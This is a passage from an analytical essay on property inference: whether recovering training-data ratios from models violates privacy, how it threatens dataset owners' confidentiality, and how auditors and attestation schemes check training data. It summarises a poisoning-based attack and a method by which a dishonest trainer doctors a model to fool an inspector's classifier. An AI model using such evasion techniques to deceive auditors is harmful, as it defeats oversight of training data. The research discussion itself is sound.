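2. A group ratio would be almost the same without any one person's record.
3. Learning a fact that would be almost the same without a person's record doesn't breach that person's privacy.

If all three are true, recovering a group ratio breaches nobody's privacy.

Domingo-Ferrer relies mainly on the first. Statisticians who protect databases worry about two kinds of disclosure: linking a record to the person it describes, and learning a confidential fact about a person with great precision. Recovering a ratio does neither. The properties inferred in the best-known attacks, such as whether a classifier learned from noisy images, might embarrass the model's producer but reveal hardly anything about an individual.

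*Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known defence of the third premise. Medical studies found that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who hears that Mr. S smokes can conclude that he has a raised risk. The studies took place before Mr. S was born, so they can't have violated his privacy. Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues write that to conclude otherwise "is to define science to be a privacy attack."

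Bun and colleagues were defending the US Census Bureau's use of differential privacy for the 2020 census. Critics had used a protected trial version of the data to predict the ethnicity of 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their names and addresses. The predictions were as accurate as ones based on the 2010 census data, so the critics concluded that the protection might be inadequate. Bun and colleagues reply that such a prediction describes how names, places and ethnicity are correlated. A voter's predicted ethnicity can therefore change when the voter moves house.

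The two sides use different baselines. The older approach compares what an observer knows after a release with what they knew before it. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) objects that this counts every general finding as a violation, including the link between smoking and cancer. Differential privacy instead compares a release that uses a person's record with one that leaves it out. By that standard, the ratio poses little privacy risk to a child in a large collection of X-rays, because removing one record hardly changes it.

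### Where the argument fails

The second premise is false when the data comes from one person or a few. Domingo-Ferrer accepts this for a phone that trains on its owner's health measurements. A firm that trains a model on the sick-leave records of its eight employees exposes them nearly as much, because each accounts for 12.5 percentage points of any ratio.

One objection to the first premise is that revealing a ratio can harm a group as a whole. *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* gives the example of a hospital that treats many people with HIV and keeps this quiet to avoid stigma. If the rate became known, the stigma could fall on anyone seen entering the building, including people whose records the hospital never used. But research on smoking also harmed smokers as a group, for instance by giving insurers a reason to charge them more, and few people would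 call that research a breach of privacy. The patients would suffer the same stigma if the hospital published the rate itself. Their complaint is serious, but it is about what people do with the rate, however they learned it.

The third premise is the most doubtful. In *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*, Han and Wang study "non-independent reasoning", which means learning about one record from others that follow the same distribution. They point out that differential privacy assumes this is never a violation, although an accurate inference could disclose something private.

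Suppose Alice knows that her neighbour Neil attends a certain clinic, and believes that about 5% of its patients have HIV. If she then learns from the clinic's model that the share is 60%, she will think Neil probably has HIV, even if the clinic left his record out. Bun and colleagues could correctly answer that Alice would draw the same conclusion about any patient there, but that doesn't help Neil. Under differential privacy, he loses almost nothing by letting the clinic use his record, but people may still learn things about him. No patient could have prevented Alice's inference just by withholding their own record, though all of them together could have.

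If the share is 100%, Alice knows Neil's diagnosis for certain. This meets Domingo-Ferrer's own definition of attribute disclosure, which doesn't require her to find Neil's record, only that every record that might be his has the same value. So a ratio close to 0% or 100% is another exception, besides the phone, when the observer knows who is in the data. These extreme ratios are also the easiest to detect.

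For a large dataset with a middling ratio, such as the share of girls in the X-ray collection, I think the argument succeeds.

### The owner's secret

The hospital's own complaint doesn't depend on any of these premises. *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* separates individual privacy from the confidentiality of a dataset, whose loss wrongs the owner who meant to keep the data's statistics secret. Yang and colleagues describe how this could happen when firms sell trained models through marketplaces such as the one run by Databricks, a data company. Buyers can download or query the models, and a buyer may be a competitor. A large dataset doesn't protect the owner here, since a ratio across a million customers may be worth more than one across a hundred.

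The owner loses something only if competitors don't already know the ratio and the estimate is accurate enough to change what a competitor does. Most examples in the literature do poorly on the second condition.

One example is a customer-service model that reveals a company mainly serves people with low incomes. The closest experiment is the one on patients' sex in medical dialogues. Simple counting worked well there when a model had learned to write whole dialogues, and for one base model, 500 generated texts brought the average error below two percentage points. A rival with estimates that good could easily tell a customer base with 70% low earners from one with 50%. But a service model may learn to write only the company's answers, and estimates from models trained that way were much less accurate. Customers are also less likely to mention their income than patients are to reveal their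 sex. The rival would probably learn more from the company's prices and advertisements. A generator of artificial customer records with an income column would be a much worse leak, since the rival could count the low-income rows.

Suri and Evans give the example of a company's spam filter. An outsider who can tell near the end of a financial quarter that 80% of the filter's training e-mails were negative in tone, rather than 50%, could suspect that the company is about to report poor results. Chase, Ghosh and Mahloujifar tested the record-planting attack from *Property Inference From Poisoning* on a harder version, in which it had to distinguish between 5% and 10% negative e-mails. They used e-mails from the energy company Enron and a program that labels text as positive or negative. The attack was over 90% accurate. An observer without the model would need a random sample of about 175 e-mails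 to match that accuracy.

A trader would still struggle to profit from this. Anyone can plant e-mails by sending them to a company, but few outsiders could supply a tenth of its filter's training data, as this attack required. Also, if the filter learned from three years of mail and the share of negative e-mails doubled from 5% to 10% in the last quarter, the share over the whole period would rise only to 5.4%. Even if the filter learned from that quarter alone and the mood of the e-mails always matched the company's results, about 31% of the warnings would be wrong, assuming 90% accuracy and one bad quarter in five.

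*Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* directly measures how accurately the counting attack recovers a hospital's disease rates. The table gives the attack's smallest and largest average errors across three base models and both fine-tuning methods.

| Patients' concern | True share | Smallest error (points) | Largest error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental disorders | 5.1% | 0.6 | 2.6 |
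| Digestive disorders | 12.7% | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| Childbirth | 10.6% | 4.6 | 8.0 |

A rival deciding whether to open a maternity ward would care most about childbirth, where the estimates are worst. The estimate with the largest error was probably under 3%, about a quarter of the true share. The share of patients with HIV would be even harder to estimate. If it were 1% at one hospital and 0.4% elsewhere, the difference would be no bigger than the smallest error in the table. A clinic where most patients have HIV would be easy to identify, but its specialty would already be public knowledge.

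Yang and colleagues use a bank's loan default rate as their example and warn that revealing a high rate could lead to a bank run. If a model predicts defaults with well-calibrated probabilities, its average prediction for typical customers is roughly the default rate in its training data. A bank that sells such a model has little reason to object when the buyer learns the rate, because the rate is nearly part of what it sold. The bank could balance the data before training, but the predicted probabilities would then need correcting, and the correction would reveal the rate again.

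### Checking a training set from outside

Outsiders can also use the same techniques to inspect a model, which Domingo-Ferrer considers the more relevant use. Juarez and colleagues designed an audit for journalists and researchers who can query a company's model but don't have the company's cooperation. The auditor needs to know which learning algorithm the company used and what a proper training set would look like, for example one with equal numbers of men and women.

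1. The auditor trains a reference model on balanced data.
2. The auditor trains a simple classifier to tell the company's model from the reference model by how accurate each is on batches of queries.
3. The auditor measures how well this classifier does on queries about each group. A large gap between the groups suggests that the company's data under-represented one of them.
4. To see how large a gap arises by chance, the auditor repeats the procedure many times with another balanced model in place of the company's.

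The auditor raises an alarm if the company's gap is larger than 90% of the chance gaps, so a company with balanced data has a 10% risk of a false alarm. The table shows how often the audit caught unbalanced training sets in two experiments, and how often an auditor would have caught them from the model's accuracy gap alone. One model predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, for white and Asian patients. The other predicts the incomes of men and women in California. White patients and men were the larger groups.

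| Share of the larger group | Dosing: audit | Dosing: accuracy gap | Income: audit | Income: accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 10% |
| 90% | 82% | 63% | 80% | 0% |
| 80% | 38% | 17% | 41% | 0% |
| 70% | 24% | 0% | 24% | 0% |
| 60% | 12% | 0% | 15% | 0% |

The accuracy gap was useless for income because the models were usually more accurate on women, even when the data included few women. To check that other changes don't trigger the audit, Juarez and colleagues also tested models trained on equal numbers of young and old faces from a different mix of photo collections. The audit flagged 8% of these models, about what chance would produce.

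In most cases, these results wouldn't support a public accusation. Juarez and colleagues did not measure how often the audit is right when it flags a model, because that depends on how common unbalanced training sets are. Suppose 20 companies out of 100 train on data that is 80% men and the other 80 train on balanced data. The audit would flag about eight companies from each group, so half of the accusations would be false. If the 20 had left women out entirely, about 71% of the accusations would be correct, and a stricter threshold could raise that share because the two kinds of model are then almost perfectly separable. At 60% men, the audit flags barely more models than it does with balanced data, so passing it doesn't show that a company's data was balanced.

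A correct alarm doesn't prove harm either. When 20% of the dosing data came from Asian patients, the models' errors were slightly smaller for Asian patients than for white ones. The audit can still weaken a company's excuses when its model does worse on one group. The company can say the task is harder for that group, but evidence of missing data suggests a remedy. I would treat an alarm as grounds for asking to see the company's records.

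### Proving a claimed composition

In *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning*, Duddu, Das and colleagues (2023) study how a company that cooperates with an inspection could prove a claim about its training data to a customer or regulator without showing the data. They expect regulation to create demand for such proofs, citing a 2022 US bill and the European Commission's draft of the AI Act, which called for training data with "appropriate statistical properties".

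In the less demanding method, the inspector uses a meta-classifier, trained on shadow models, to read the weights of the model's first layer. The meta-classifier was set to accept at most 5% of false claims, then tested on claims that a training set was balanced to within ten percentage points. It accepted 53% of true claims about the share of girls in bone-age data, 13% of those about the share of women in census data and 10% of those about the share of white people in census data. Most honest trainers with balanced census data would therefore fail the inspection. Claims that a group made up all or none of the census data were easy to confirm.

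A dishonest trainer can also alter the model's first layer until the model passes the trainer's own copy of the inspector's classifier, then retrain the other layers to restore accuracy. For several bone-age ratios, including 50%, this fooled the inspector every time. Training the classifier on doctored models prevented this at 50%. Duddu and colleagues describe the improved check as robust, although for some census ratios it still accepted about a third of the doctored models.

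In their other method, which is cryptographic, the trainer splits every number in the data into two random-looking shares and sends each share to a separate server. The number 7, for example, could be split into 83 and 24, which add up to 107 and leave a remainder of 7 when divided by 100. If each record has a 1 for a girl and a 0 for a boy, each server can add up its own shares, and combining the two totals in the same way gives the number of girls. The servers also train the model on these shares, so the trainer can't present one dataset and use another.

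This method makes no mistakes as long as the servers follow the rules and don't pool their shares. Counting takes few resources, but training even small models took 18 to 35 minutes and moved 229 to 1,438 gigabytes of data. Duddu and colleagues therefore suggest starting with the less demanding check and letting rejected trainers ask for the cryptographic one. With balanced census data, the first check would reject nearly nine out of ten honest trainers, who would then have to ask for the second.

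The cryptographic method also can't verify that the records are true. The bone-age model doesn't use the child's sex as an input, so a trainer could mark boys as girls without changing the model, though this would not mislead an inspector who reads the weights.

### Hiding the ratio from auditors

Any protection that hides a ratio from competitors can also hide it from an outside auditor, but some protections mislead the auditor more than others. If a company balances its data before training, an audit that finds balanced data is correct. Unlearning a property or steering a generator's output changes the model but not the training data, so an auditor who counts 50% women in the output could clear a company whose data contained 10%. The cheating trainer's method is essentially property unlearning with a different target.

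Protecting individual records causes no such conflict. Duddu and colleagues suggest using differential privacy alongside their inspections, and expect it to make the check that needs less computation more accurate when the inspector knows the privacy settings, as it did for Suri and colleagues' attack. A cryptographic proof also remains possible when the finished model reveals nothing, because the proof is based on the data. An owner could hide a ratio from buyers and still prove it to a regulator, but journalists could not check it without the owner's cooperation.

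### How official guidance lists the leak

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of the US standards institute NIST's guide to attacks on AI systems, lists this leak, which it calls property inference, under "Privacy Compromises", next to membership inference. A 2023 edition also put it under privacy attacks. But the guide describes a loss of confidentiality, in which an attacker might learn "potentially confidential information about the training set" that the owner didn't mean to release. The guide uses "privacy" broadly enough to cover the theft of a model's design, so the heading is no evidence that the people in the data have been wronged.

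*Infer Training Data Membership*, an entry in the online AI threat database PromptRiskDB, treats learning "global characteristics of the data" as part of membership inference, although the two leaks need different protections.

Vassilev and colleagues report that several papers found differential privacy ineffective against property inference, and they recommend no other defense. Their guidance is voluntary and sets no acceptable level of risk. It lists the attack for predictive AI but not among the nine privacy entries in its index for generative AI, although counting a generator's outputs is one of the simplest ways to recover a ratio. The guide cites an attack on image generators, but in the chapter on predictive models.
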